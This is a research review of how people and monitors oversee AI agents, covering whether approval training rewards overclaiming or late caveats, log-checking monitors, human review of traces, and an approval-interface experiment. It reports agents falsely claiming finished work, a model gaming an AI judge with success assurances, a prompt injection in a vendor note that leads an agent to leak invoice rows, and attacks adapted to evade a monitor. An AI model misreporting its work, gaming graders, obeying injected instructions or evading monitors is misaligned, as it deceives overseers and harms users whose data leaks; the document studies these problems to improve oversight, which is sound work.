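Many developers train models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate or compare a model's answers and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. If the raters see an agent's report but not its log, they can't tell whether the work is finished or only described that way. Smyth and colleagues argue that an agent may then get a lower rating for disclosing partial coverage than for claiming full coverage, so training would penalise disclosure.

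The same argument applies to where an agent puts bad news. Suppose raters take 2 points off a report whenever they read a caveat. A caveat in the first sentence lowers the score by the full 2 points, while one in paragraph 8 that only 21% of raters reach lowers it by an average of 0.4. If the agent leaves the caveat out, and raters discover the problem one time in ten and take off 5 points when they do, the average loss is 0.5. Training on these ratings would favour a late caveat over an early one or none, even without the agent having a goal of hiding anything.

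The result changes with other numbers. If raters discover only one hidden problem in 20, leaving out the caveat lowers the rating by 0.25 points on average, less than any other choice. If they check every log, they find the problem wherever the report puts it, so placing the caveat late gains nothing. If raters read short reports to the end and update their beliefs as they go, they may be more forgiving when the caveat comes first and a reassuring verdict follows. Training would reward whichever position lowers the ratings least, which depends on how the raters read.

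Some evidence supports the first part of the argument, that training can reward the appearance of success. Smyth and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues (2025), who found that training on human feedback made models better at convincing evaluators but not correspondingly more correct. They also note that an earlier model, o3, made false claims about its own actions, which OpenAI blamed on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. AI graders can have the same weakness. Yang and colleagues mention a model that learned to add assurances of success to its output, which raised its scores from an AI judge but not its accuracy.

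Smyth and colleagues didn't test whether approval training caused the misleading reviews in OverclaimBench. They suggest that the training tasks may instead have been so easy that the agent always did the work it reported. Training then couldn't have taught the agent the difference between doing the work and claiming to have done it, even if the graders checked carefully. If so, better graders wouldn't be enough, and developers would need training tasks that agents are likely to leave unfinished.

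OpenAI tried something similar after the problems with o3. It trained models on impossible tasks, rewarded them for admitting failure, and reported that they made fewer false claims. But its later GPT-5.6 models were misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Training models to be honest about impossible tasks may not make them honest about tasks that are possible but tedious.

Outcome-based grading could also discourage candour by accident. The agents that disclosed unread files in OverclaimBench missed the most defects, so a grader that counted only the defects found would have given them the lowest scores on average, even without penalising caveats.

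Evidence is missing on whether training on ratings leads agents to put caveats late in their reports. Finding many late caveats wouldn't show that it does, because agents also learn from human writing and follow instructions to lead with the outcome. Yang and colleagues propose an experiment that could be adapted to test this. An evaluator would hold the agent's work fixed and compare an overstated report, an accurate one and one with too many hedges. Adding accurate reports that differ only in where the caveat appears would show whether human raters and AI graders take off fewer points when it comes late. Researchers could then train models on these ratings and see whether the models change where they put caveats.

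### Reports that a monitor builds from the log

If an agent's account of its own work is unreliable, something else could write part of the report. The simplest option is a program that doesn't use AI. OverclaimBench's program can count the files an agent has read, so an interface could display "31 of 50 files read" above the agent's verdict. This would expose an incomplete review even if the agent claimed it was complete. But a program can count only what someone has defined in advance, and it can't determine whether switching off a backup job was sensible.

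An AI monitor can check a wider range of claims. Yang and colleagues built one, FaithDetector, which compares each claim in a report with the preceding log. It detected 87% of the claims that human annotators had marked as unfaithful, and 91% of its alarms were correct. GPT-6 Astra, the model underlying FaithDetector, detected only 60% when the researchers simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. These results are much better than those of the model that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had to discard, so a monitor's quality evidently depends heavily on the model and the method. Yang and colleagues warn that training agents against an imperfect detector might teach them to evade it.

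FaithDetector checks what the report claims. Finding something important that the report leaves out is probably harder, because the monitor has to decide what the user would care about. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, created AgentMonBench to test this ability. Its three parts contain 100 examples each:

- SpecGAP removes several conditions from a program's written requirements. The monitor has to notice what the program does that the remaining text doesn't specify.
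- SilentSwap changes five behaviours of a program so that they contradict the requirements but the existing tests still pass.
- FeedbackTrace uses real sessions from SWE-chat and stops each one just before the user objects to something. The monitor has to identify the decision that the user most needed to confirm.

The test in FeedbackTrace is the closest to writing the caveat missing from a final report. Sun and colleagues scored eight models acting as monitors, from 0 to 1, on how well their answers agreed with the reference answers. The models scored between 0.26 and 0.51 when they read the original log. When the researchers grouped the log entries by task, with each request next to the actions and responses that followed it, scores rose for seven of the eight models, but the best was only 0.52.

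Monitors also have trouble with long logs. For three of the models, the share of answers that cited at least one correct piece of evidence fell from 67% in the shortest third of sessions to 42% in the longest third. Grouping the entries raised the share in the longest sessions by about 11 percentage points. Arrangement therefore affects AI readers as well as human ones, although grouping changes more than the order of the entries.

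A monitor that writes caveats also has to know when none is needed. Sun and colleagues tested this with 50 sessions that contained a decision worth disclosing and 50 that didn't. The last column of the table gives the monitors' sensitivity, calculated from these results with the same formula as for overseers:

| Monitor | Log entries | Flagged when it should | Flagged when it shouldn't | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
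| GPT-5.6 Luna | Original | 90% | 88% | 0.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Grouped | 94% | 84% | 0.6 |
| Kimi K3 | Original | 50% | 40% | 0.3 |
| Kimi K3 | Grouped | 58% | 30% | 0.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | Original | 46% | 36% | 0.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | Grouped | 54% | 16% | 1.1 |

With the original log, all three monitors were barely better than chance. GPT-5.6 Luna missed little only because it flagged nearly everything. Grouping helped, but the exact figures are uncertain because there were only 50 sessions of each kind.

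In practice, decisions worth disclosing may occur in far fewer than half of sessions. If they occur in 10 of every 100, GLM-5.3 with grouped entries would raise an alarm in about 20, and only 5 of those alarms would be correct. If such a monitor's caveats appeared at the top of every report, an overseer would soon have good reason to skip them.

Better access to the log won't fix most of these mistakes. For the same three models, Sun and colleagues traced where the monitors had failed on FeedbackTrace. The relevant events were in the monitor's input every time, but the monitor misjudged which decision mattered or didn't fully explain it. These models are weaker than GPT-6 Astra, which FaithDetector uses, so current models may do better.

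Sun and colleagues also tried their method in Codex on five research tasks. The method prompted the agent to review its work at certain points, using a checklist and tools for finding evidence. In one task, Codex without the review reported that it had verified a connection to an outside service. With the review, it found that the check had reused a saved response, and reported that the live connection remained unverified. In another task, it noticed that some of a model's training data came from its test data, so the model's apparent improvement wasn't trustworthy.

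These cases are encouraging but weak evidence. The researchers ran each task only once with the review and once without. They didn't test a plain reminder to check the work, which might have been enough. The agent also reviewed its own work, so the review wasn't independent monitoring.

A review can also lead an agent to ask about an unclear request before it delivers a result, as happened in one of the five tasks. The user had asked for the best configuration of a model without saying whether accuracy or recall (the share of real cases that the model finds) mattered more. Without the review, Codex chose accuracy and explained that assumption in its final report. With the review, it asked first. The user chose accuracy, so the outcome was the same, but asking could have kept Codex from delivering the wrong configuration to a user who preferred recall.

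## How do people check long records of agent work?

An overseer who doubts a final report can open the log or the trace. Most evidence on how people do this comes from software developers and researchers, who rarely read the whole record. They choose which parts to read, which limits the mistakes they can find.

### What developers read and what they skip

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, nearly all of whom used agents several times a week. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, and mostly talked about reviewing the result afterwards. Some were much stricter than others. One read and approved every line because colleagues might need to know exactly how the code worked, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

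The developers had four shortcuts for reviewing finished work:

- They treated the agent's plan as a description of what it had done. One looked only at the plan and the outcome and didn't care what happened in between.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed for anything odd. One glanced at the name and inputs of each new function and asked the agent about any that seemed unnecessary.
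- They trusted the agent on unfamiliar ground. One released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that it "looked legit".

Reading an agent's plan instead of its record is risky, because the agents that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied dropped an average of 28% of their planned steps. But such shortcuts are understandable. Developers said they understood an agent's code less well than their own, and had to review all of it again after each correction because the agent might have changed something else. If an agent writes 500 lines and corrects them three times, a careful reviewer reads 2,000 lines in total.

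Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers. The developers mostly gave agents small tasks, which made live monitoring easy to skip. People skim the results of longer runs too. In *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 14 researchers how they usually review an agent's output. Thirteen skimmed and focused on what looked important, 12 asked the agent follow-up questions, and only two read everything from beginning to end.

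A person has to suspect a problem to ask a useful follow-up question. In separate interviews with 12 researchers, Suh and colleagues heard about serious mistakes that people had found by luck or expertise. One researcher discovered by accident that an agent had limited an experiment to 20 samples instead of 2,000. Another noticed a suspicious result and traced it to a faulty line that had invalidated the whole experiment.

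Attention can also fall within a single task. In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) watched four software engineers use an agent to write a short script. Most read the agent's plan carefully, but two looked away while it worked. Afterwards, none could correctly recall how many functions the script had. That detail may not matter, but only two understood what the first function did. Four people are too few to establish a general pattern, but if this pattern is common, users pay less attention to problems that arise during the work than they paid to the plan.

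### Checks that could expose the mistake

People can check an agent's work several times and still miss a mistake if none of the checks would reveal it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew Python to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's first solution was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. In the remaining two, a check failed and a comment pointed out the problem. Participants were told that the checks covered only basic functions, and they could read the code, run their own examples or question the agent.

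Participants readily identified faulty code when a check failed, but fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). The rate ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so it would probably be quite different with other defects.

One task was to calculate a customer's balance from approved, refunded and cancelled charges. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A generic check, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to "check the code", might not expose this. Testing a cancelled charge is more specific to the task but wouldn't expose the defect. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would expose it, because the balance should be zero.

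Half of the solutions that initially passed the automatic checks were faulty. If a further check gives the same result with or without the defect, the chance of a defect is still 50%, however reassuring the result looks. Passing the refund test would rule this defect out.

The researchers traced how far participants got with each silent defect:

| Stage reached | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Received a solution with a silent defect | 71 |
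| Did more than the compulsory check | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. The biggest drop-off was between doing an extra check and checking something specific to the task. In five cases, people had evidence of the defect in front of them but didn't realise what it meant.

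A specific caveat might help at both points. An overseer who read "The tests don't cover refunds" would know which example to try and what a strange balance might mean. They would have to read it before they finished checking, which is a reason to put it early. The experiment included no such caveats, so it can't show whether they would have helped.

### Feeling sure and looking closely

Participants who missed a silent defect were usually confident in their solution. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 (79%) of the 43 solutions with a missed defect. In the first round of three tasks, average confidence was 4.12 when people missed the defect and 4.30 when they fixed it. Participants then saw their results, but their confidence matched their performance no better in the second round.

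People were better at judging how thoroughly they had checked. The sixteen participants who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they caught the defect. In an interface, the question "Did you check this more carefully than usual?" might therefore be more informative than "Are you sure?"

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Fixing the code presumably took some of the extra time. They also spent a larger share of their time on the successful tasks not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

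Eye movements were less informative. Participants wore glasses that tracked their gaze, and overall their eyes paused less often per minute on tasks where they resolved the defect (147 times, compared with 167). But among the 16 people who caught one defect and missed the other, the difference was reversed. *Let the Agent Do It* reports a similar problem in another eye-tracking study, *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), where developers looked longer at code labelled as AI-written but didn't review it more thoroughly overall. Even if an interface could confirm that an overseer had looked at a caveat, that wouldn't show whether they had thought about it.

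A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with a failed check, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The evidence is weak because the second figure comes from only six people. If the effect is real, people overseeing an agent that usually succeeds will have few reminders to look closely.

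### Starting from the answer

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. They used Magentic-UI, an interface for supervising an agent that browses the web. The interface shows the agent's plan, a description of each action, screenshots and a final answer.

In the first study, people gave the agent tasks and checked its work however they liked. Four focused on the final answer instead of the trace, and four others investigated only if something in the answer looked wrong. These approaches are efficient if people can spot errors from the answer alone.

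People often didn't check the records. One study task was to calculate how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets for four visits. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. The most common error, in six attempts, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them worked out the right answer. A guessed ticket price still produces a believable total, so someone who opens the trace only when the answer looks suspicious would have no reason to open it.

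The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price. Two participants noticed, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

Opening the trace didn't always reveal the error either. In a simpler task, one participant used the agent to order a pizza with two side dishes. According to the trace, the agent had added all three items to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser contained only two. A trace can include the agent's own claims about its actions, so checking a final report against the trace may miss an error that appears in both.

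If overseers generally start with the answer, the best place for a note like "I estimated the youth price" is beside the total. The study didn't test this, because all participants used the same interface.

### Showing the process or the outcome

The aquarium mistakes were in the trace, but the trace was long and repetitive. For the second study, the researchers made three shorter displays by hand, each with links to marked screenshots:

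- A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in sequence, so it concentrated on the process.
- A cited answer explained the result in a short text, with links to the evidence.
- A specification listed what had to be true for the answer to be correct, and the assumptions the agent had made. It concentrated on the outcome.

Participants then judged finished answers. They could also choose "insufficient information", which counted as right for some tasks.

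| Display | Right judgements of wrong answers | Right judgements of correct answers | Mean time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 427 s |
| Cited answer | 52% | 83% | 294 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 542 s |

People judged both wrong and correct answers most accurately with the specification, so its advantage doesn't seem to come from a general readiness to reject answers. However, each display was used with a different set of three tasks, and the specification's tasks may have been easier. There were also only 23 judgements of wrong answers per display, of which 9, 12 and 15 were right, and differences of that size could be due to chance.

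People using the specification also spent longer on the wrong answers. They consulted the original trace eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the cited answer. Some complained that the list felt disconnected from what the agent had done, but this may have helped them if it led them to check the trace.

A process that looks sensible can make a wrong answer more convincing. Six of the 12 participants justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the agent's process seemed reasonable or logical. A flowchart of the database migration might show "copy tables", "switch application" and "run tests". These steps are sensible, but the flowchart would look the same if the agent had copied an outdated version of the tables.

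Seeing the process can still help people notice a missing step. One participant correctly rejected an answer because the agent had never checked whether the people reviewing a place had children, as the task required. The flowchart is less helpful when the agent did a step badly, since a box labelled "copy tables" doesn't show whether the tables were copied correctly.

### Faster checking and false confidence

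For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added a specification to the full trace and linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the original trace and four with the new interface. Half of the answers were wrong.

The researchers reported the differences as Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations, so that measures with different units can be compared:

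$$g = \left(1 - \frac{3}{4\,df - 1}\right) \times \frac{M_{\text{new}} - M_{\text{old}}}{SD}$$

$M_{\text{new}}$ and $M_{\text{old}}$ are the two averages, and $SD$ is the typical spread of individual results. The bracketed term corrects for small samples, and $df$ is roughly the number of results. People took an average of 271 seconds to identify a wrong answer with the original trace and 230 seconds with the new interface. The difference is −41 seconds and the spread is about 62, so the ratio is −0.67, and the correction brings it to −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

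Accuracy barely changed, with a g of 0.18. Participants judged 35 of 48 answers correctly with the original trace and 37 of 48 with the new interface. The averages in the paper make it possible to work out where the two extra correct judgements came from:

| | Original trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers identified | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
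| Confidence when accepting a correct answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

People didn't catch any more wrong answers with the new interface, and they were much more confident that the ones they missed were right (g = 0.85).

With the original trace, people were 1.4 points less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a correct one. With the new interface, this difference disappeared, so lower confidence was no longer a sign that they had accepted a wrong answer.

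The researchers suggest that incorrect tick marks might have contributed to the false confidence. The interface put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent had met according to its own trace, even if the trace was wrong, so a column of ticks could look like an independent inspection. The researchers didn't test a version without the ticks.

All of these estimates are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on the time to find errors runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the new interface may not have been faster. For confidence in missed errors, the interval runs from 0.01 to 1.88, so the effect could be anywhere from almost zero to very large.

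### Finding a fact and judging the work

A better display can help people find facts in a trace. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) asked eight people questions about what an agent had done, such as how it had spent its time and which files it had produced. They compared a new interface with an existing dashboard that offered the same categories of information. Participants answered 93% of questions correctly with the new interface and 80% with the dashboard, and took 90 seconds per question rather than 145.

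Each of these questions had an answer in the trace, and participants received guidance on where to look. An overseer also has to decide what to ask. They can find out from the record how long the agent spent on testing, but to judge whether it ran the right tests, they also need to know what the user wanted and what could go wrong. This difference might explain why Zhao and colleagues found that accuracy improved and Grunde-McLaughlin's group didn't, although the studies also differed in their agents and tasks.

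Even trained people disagree about which steps are mistakes. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), annotators practised on separate examples, then marked errors step by step in long agent records and gave evidence for each. Their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.538. An ordinary user with less time is unlikely to identify mistakes more reliably.

### Where the order of the record comes in

In the study of the three displays, one participant said that an early error shows that everything after it is unreliable, but that the cited answer made this hard to check if it reversed the order of the steps.

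Suppose the migration agent copies an outdated version of the customer tables, then checks that the copy matches its source, switches the application over and runs the tests. Every step after the first can succeed despite the mistake. An overseer who reads in order could spot the outdated source at the first step and stop. One who reads backwards sees all the successful steps first, and may have decided that the work is sound before reaching the mistake.

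Another participant asked for the assumptions in order of importance. This fits with what a participant in the later study predicted, which was that they would check only some of a long list of requirements. If one of ten assumptions is wrong and an overseer checks three at random, they have a 30% chance of checking the wrong assumption. Putting the assumptions in a better order could raise that chance.

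Importance alone may not give the best order, however. Suppose one assumption has a 1% chance of being wrong and would cost $1,000 if it were, while another has a 30% chance and would cost $200. The expected losses are $10 and $60, so the overseer should check the second one first if both take equally long.

The two comments support different orders for steps and assumptions. Steps depend on earlier steps, so it helps to see them in the order they happened. Assumptions are often independent of one another, so an overseer can start with whichever most needs checking.

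Suh and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of arrangement. Their 14 participants reviewed one long research run in a standard workspace with a chat transcript and another in Atlas, which also displays the run as a branching tree. Both workspaces recorded the directions the agent had pursued, postponed and ruled out. With the transcript, participants often found the abandoned directions almost invisible because they were buried in a long sequence. Participants rated their understanding of the agent's decisions at a median of 3.8 out of 7 with the transcript and 6.0 with Atlas.

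This is good evidence that people can miss information that is available to them. But the tree changed the layout and emphasis as well as the order, and Atlas added other ways to view the results. The ratings also measured how well people felt they understood the run, not whether they found mistakes. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin's last study showed false confidence, so the two shouldn't be treated as the same. Some participants found the interfaces equally useful for harder questions, such as whether two findings contradicted each other.

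None of these studies changed only the order of a trace while keeping its content and design the same. They were also too small to detect a modest effect. In Grunde-McLaughlin's last study, people identified 54% of wrong answers, and there were 24 judgements of wrong answers for each interface. Researchers would need about 380 for each order to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 64%.

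## Does rearranging the same facts change what people approve?

An experiment on approval requests, published in November 2026, comes closer to isolating the effect of arrangement than the trace studies, which changed more than the arrangement of the record. Two of the experiment's interfaces contained the same facts. Hossain and colleagues designed one of them, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, to reveal harm that an overseer can't see in any single step.

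### A forbidden result from permitted steps

Suppose a company asks an agent to reconcile its supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. While working, the agent reads a vendor's note in which an attacker has hidden instructions. The agent follows them and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

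An overseer who sees only this request has no obvious reason to refuse it. The agent is allowed to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file has an ordinary name. The request is wrong because of what the agent put in the file several steps earlier. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, which people can recognise only by relating the request to earlier events. A local violation, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient, is visible in the request itself.

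A chronological log contains everything the overseer needs, but they have to find the relevant entries and connect them. The ledger connects them by quoting the user's original restriction at the top and placing the file's history below it, beside the exact transfer awaiting approval. It includes a statement just above the decision buttons that "the attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and that the agent would send it to the auditor. The ledger highlights the events behind this statement, which the overseer can open. It doesn't mark the transfer as a violation, so the overseer still has to compare the transfer with the restriction.

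In the full system, the evidence comes from a separate monitor that records the agent's actions and tracks which files each file was made from. The monitor never relies on the agent's own account, which might leave out the raw rows.

### Four interfaces and 960 decisions

The experiment had 80 volunteers, with 20 using each of four interfaces. After two practice trials, each person decided whether to approve six legitimate and six unsafe requests, for 960 decisions in total. The tasks involved email and calendars, shared documents, and purchasing, and the longest had 12 steps. In the table, the sensitivity $d'$ is calculated from the approval rates.

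| Interface | Information | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 1.3 |
| Detailed prompt | Adds the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 1.4 |
| Chronological log | Adds the user's restriction and all earlier events | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 1.6 |
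| Ledger | Same facts as the log, reorganised | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 1.8 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Unsafe approvals were 30.8 percentage points lower with the ledger than with the conventional prompt. The extra information in the log accounts for 22.5 of those points, and reorganising the same facts into the ledger accounts for the other 8.3. The extra information also took time to read. The median decision took more than twice as long with the log as with the conventional prompt.

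Approvals of legitimate requests fell too, so people with more information were partly just more inclined to refuse. But the rise in $d'$ suggests they also got better at telling unsafe requests from legitimate ones.

### How large the ledger's advantage could be

People approved 39 of 120 unsafe requests with the log and 29 of 120 with the ledger. After Hossain and colleagues adjusted for task type and length, trial order, and differences between people and scenarios, the approval rate was 7.9 percentage points lower with the ledger, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher.

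The ledger might therefore stop people from approving almost one in five unsafe requests, or it might lead them to approve a few more than the log does. The interval is Bayesian, so it has a 95% probability of containing the true difference if the statistical model is right. If the probabilities roughly follow a bell curve, there is about a 90% chance that the ledger reduces unsafe approvals at all. This result is a good reason to test the ledger again, but it only weakly supports choosing it over a log.

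For legitimate requests, the adjusted difference was −1.7 points, with an interval from −10.9 to 7.5. Even a small drop in legitimate approvals could matter in practice, because unsafe requests are much rarer in real use than in the experiment, where they made up half the total. If 5 in every 1,000 requests are unsafe, the raw rates imply that the ledger would prevent about 0.4 unsafe approvals and cause about 17 more wrong refusals per 1,000 requests. That is roughly 40 wrong refusals for each unsafe action stopped, which might be acceptable if the action would leak the company's invoices.

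The clearest difference was that people decided about 5.4 seconds faster with the ledger (interval 0.1 to 11.0 seconds). They also answered 81.7% of comprehension questions correctly, compared with 76.7% for the log, and their confidence matched their accuracy slightly better (a Brier score of 0.143 rather than 0.164). These results all favour the ledger, but they come from the same 40 people, so a few unusually careful people in the ledger group could have improved all of them.

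The volunteers were unpaid and came from social media communities, so they may differ from people who approve requests at work. The researchers also didn't preregister their analysis (commit publicly to a plan before seeing the data), and they describe their findings as exploratory.

People approved 36% of cumulative violations with the log and 28% with the ledger. Approvals of local violations fell by almost as much, from 25% to 18%. If the ledger works by connecting events, it should help mainly with cumulative violations, because local ones require no connecting. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 with each interface. The ledger may have made people more careful in general, or a single statement may be too short to explain a long chain. The groups are too small to tell, since the two rates for local violations differ by only three decisions.

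### Why this is not a pure test of order

The ledger's layout, highlighting or new statement could each explain its advantage, whatever the order of the facts. The statement is the most important addition because a hurried reader might never work it out, even though it follows logically from the log. In the migration report, a similar statement might be "The old server's backups have stopped, and the new server is missing one backup job." Both facts could be in the log, thirty entries apart. If reading them together helped an overseer, it would be because the agent or monitor had combined them, wherever the sentence appeared.

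Researchers could separate these effects by starting with the plain log and adding the statement either at the top or just above the buttons. Comparing the two positions would show the effect of order, while comparing these versions with the plain log would show the effect of composing the statement. Another version could highlight the relevant events without adding any words.

### If the composed statement is wrong

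Every statement the volunteers read was correct. In real use, the monitor would sometimes miss the connection, and the overseer would then see an organised, credible summary that omits the one fact that matters.

In a separate test without people, the monitor detected 69 of 80 cumulative violations. When the researchers used a fixed set of attacks adapted to evade it, it detected 60 of 80. Suppose the monitor detects a share $r$ of violations, and overseers approve a share $w$ of those it misses. If they approve 27.5% of the detected ones, as the volunteers did with correct statements, the ledger's unsafe approval rate is

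$$0.275\,r + w\,(1-r)$$

The corresponding rate for the log was 36.25%. When $r = 0.75$, as with the adapted attacks, the ledger loses its advantage if overseers approve more than 62.5% of the violations that the monitor misses. When $r$ is about 0.86, as in the ordinary test, that threshold rises to 91%. Volunteers with the conventional prompt, who had almost no evidence, approved 55% of unsafe requests. A reassuring but incomplete statement could plausibly produce a higher approval rate, but nobody has measured this. Hossain and colleagues call for an experiment with deliberately wrong or incomplete statements.

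Related experiments give reason for concern. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered law school admission questions with several kinds of AI support. Even with the best kind, an explanation written by a language model, they corrected only 47.5% of the AI's wrong answers. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found that, compared with giving people only the source document, such explanations increased reliance on an AI's answers and were associated with poorer detection of its errors.

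The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how people who rely too much on automated systems overlook problems the systems fail to flag and act on their incorrect advice. If the agent misses a connection in the ledger, a reviewer could overlook it too, and if the agent falsely states that the file contains only totals, the reviewer could act on that statement.

Readers might find a wrong conclusion harder to discard if it appears early in a report. In a focus group for *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026), practitioners generally wanted AI reports on software failures to begin with the most relevant information. But they warned that a plausible wrong conclusion could keep influencing their investigation after they had put the report aside. This evidence is only opinion, as the study didn't compare reports in different orders.

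### Other experiments on position

No published experiment seems to have changed only the position of a verdict or caveat in an agent's report and measured the effect on what people approve. The closest experiments used other texts or measured other outcomes. Wang and colleagues found that AI summaries influenced shoppers more when placed before customer reviews than after them, but they measured attitudes, which can't be right or wrong. Todkar moved disclaimers and found no significant effect on how much people said the disclaimers influenced them.

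*Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (2025) is partly relevant because it tested how people revise decisions. Participants saw two AI explanations, one based on content and the other on social information, and the researchers varied which was on top. Neither the type nor the accuracy of the top explanation significantly affected whether people changed their decisions. As with AI summaries on a search page, people could see both explanations at once, which may make their order less important.

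Evidence from agents' ordinary work can't isolate the effect of order. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) found that reviewers responded faster to agents' pull requests when the descriptions were more structured, but simple changes may be both easier to describe neatly and quicker to review.

Order affects AI judges. When Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, reordered the same evidence, six of seven models changed their decisions on 17% to 91% of 98 proposed actions. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a fixed hint influenced an AI judge much more when it appeared in the judge's instructions than in the middle of an agent's record. People may respond to order differently, so AI judges would be poor substitutes for them in an experiment.

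### The missing experiment

A direct test would use reports made of sentences that make sense in any position. For the migration, these could be:

- Verdict: "The database migration is complete."
- Copying: "I copied the tables to the new server."
- Backups: "The new server makes nightly backups."
- Caveat: "One backup job is off."
- Switch: "I switched the application over."

The verdict can come first or last, and the caveat can come first, beside the claim it limits, or last. If both belong at the same end, the caveat takes the outermost position and the verdict the one next to it. This gives six layouts with identical words and formatting:

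| | Caveat first | Caveat beside its claim | Caveat last |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Verdict first** | Caveat, verdict, copying, backups, switch | Verdict, copying, backups, caveat, switch | Verdict, copying, backups, switch, caveat |
| **Verdict last** | Caveat, copying, backups, switch, verdict | Copying, backups, caveat, switch, verdict | Copying, backups, switch, verdict, caveat |

The experiment also needs reports on both sound and faulty work. If only the reports on faulty work had caveats, people could succeed by refusing approval whenever they saw a caveat. Some reports on sound work should therefore have trivial caveats, such as "One demonstration job is off."

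Some faulty reports should include a caveat that reveals the fault. Others should give a wrong verdict that people can discover only by reading the log, as when an agent reports that a migration is complete but has copied an outdated version of the tables. With the second kind, order can help only by making people more likely to open the log, so the interface should offer the log and record who opens it.

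Each report should appear in every layout, with different people seeing each version, so that an unusually difficult case doesn't make one layout look worse. Besides approvals, the researchers should record how long people take to decide and how confident they are, and ask afterwards whether they remember the caveat.

People learn from earlier reports, so a reader who has seen ten caveats at the bottom knows where to look for the eleventh. Giving each person a random layout for every report would prevent this learning and hide any tendency to start skipping a familiar caveat. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated use. They show that randomising individual decisions can give biased results when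 behaviour changes in this way.

Wang and Baiocchi separate the effect of receiving advice for the first time from the effect of getting used to it. The same distinction applies to a report's layout. Suppose that moving caveats to the top reduces unsafe approvals by 10 points at first, but by only 4 points among people who have read 50 such reports. Researchers could measure both effects by keeping some people on one layout throughout and switching others partway. People who had just switched to caveats at the top would show the immediate effect, and those who had them all along would show how much of it remains.

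### How many people it would take

The ledger's result gives a starting point for the size of the experiment. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two unsafe approval rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

unsafe cases, if all the decisions are independent. For 32.5% and 24.2%, $n$ is about 460.

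Decisions by the same person are rarely independent, since someone who is careless on one case tends to be careless on others. If each person judges $m$ unsafe cases and their answers have a correlation of $\rho$, the required number of unsafe cases is multiplied by $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With six unsafe cases each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.5, so each group needs about 690 unsafe cases, or 115 people.

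Hossain and colleagues had 120 unsafe cases and 20 people per group. Under these assumptions, their experiment had only about a 22% chance of reaching significance even if the ledger really reduces unsafe approvals from 32.5% to 24.2%. An inconclusive result was therefore likely and is only weak evidence against the ledger.

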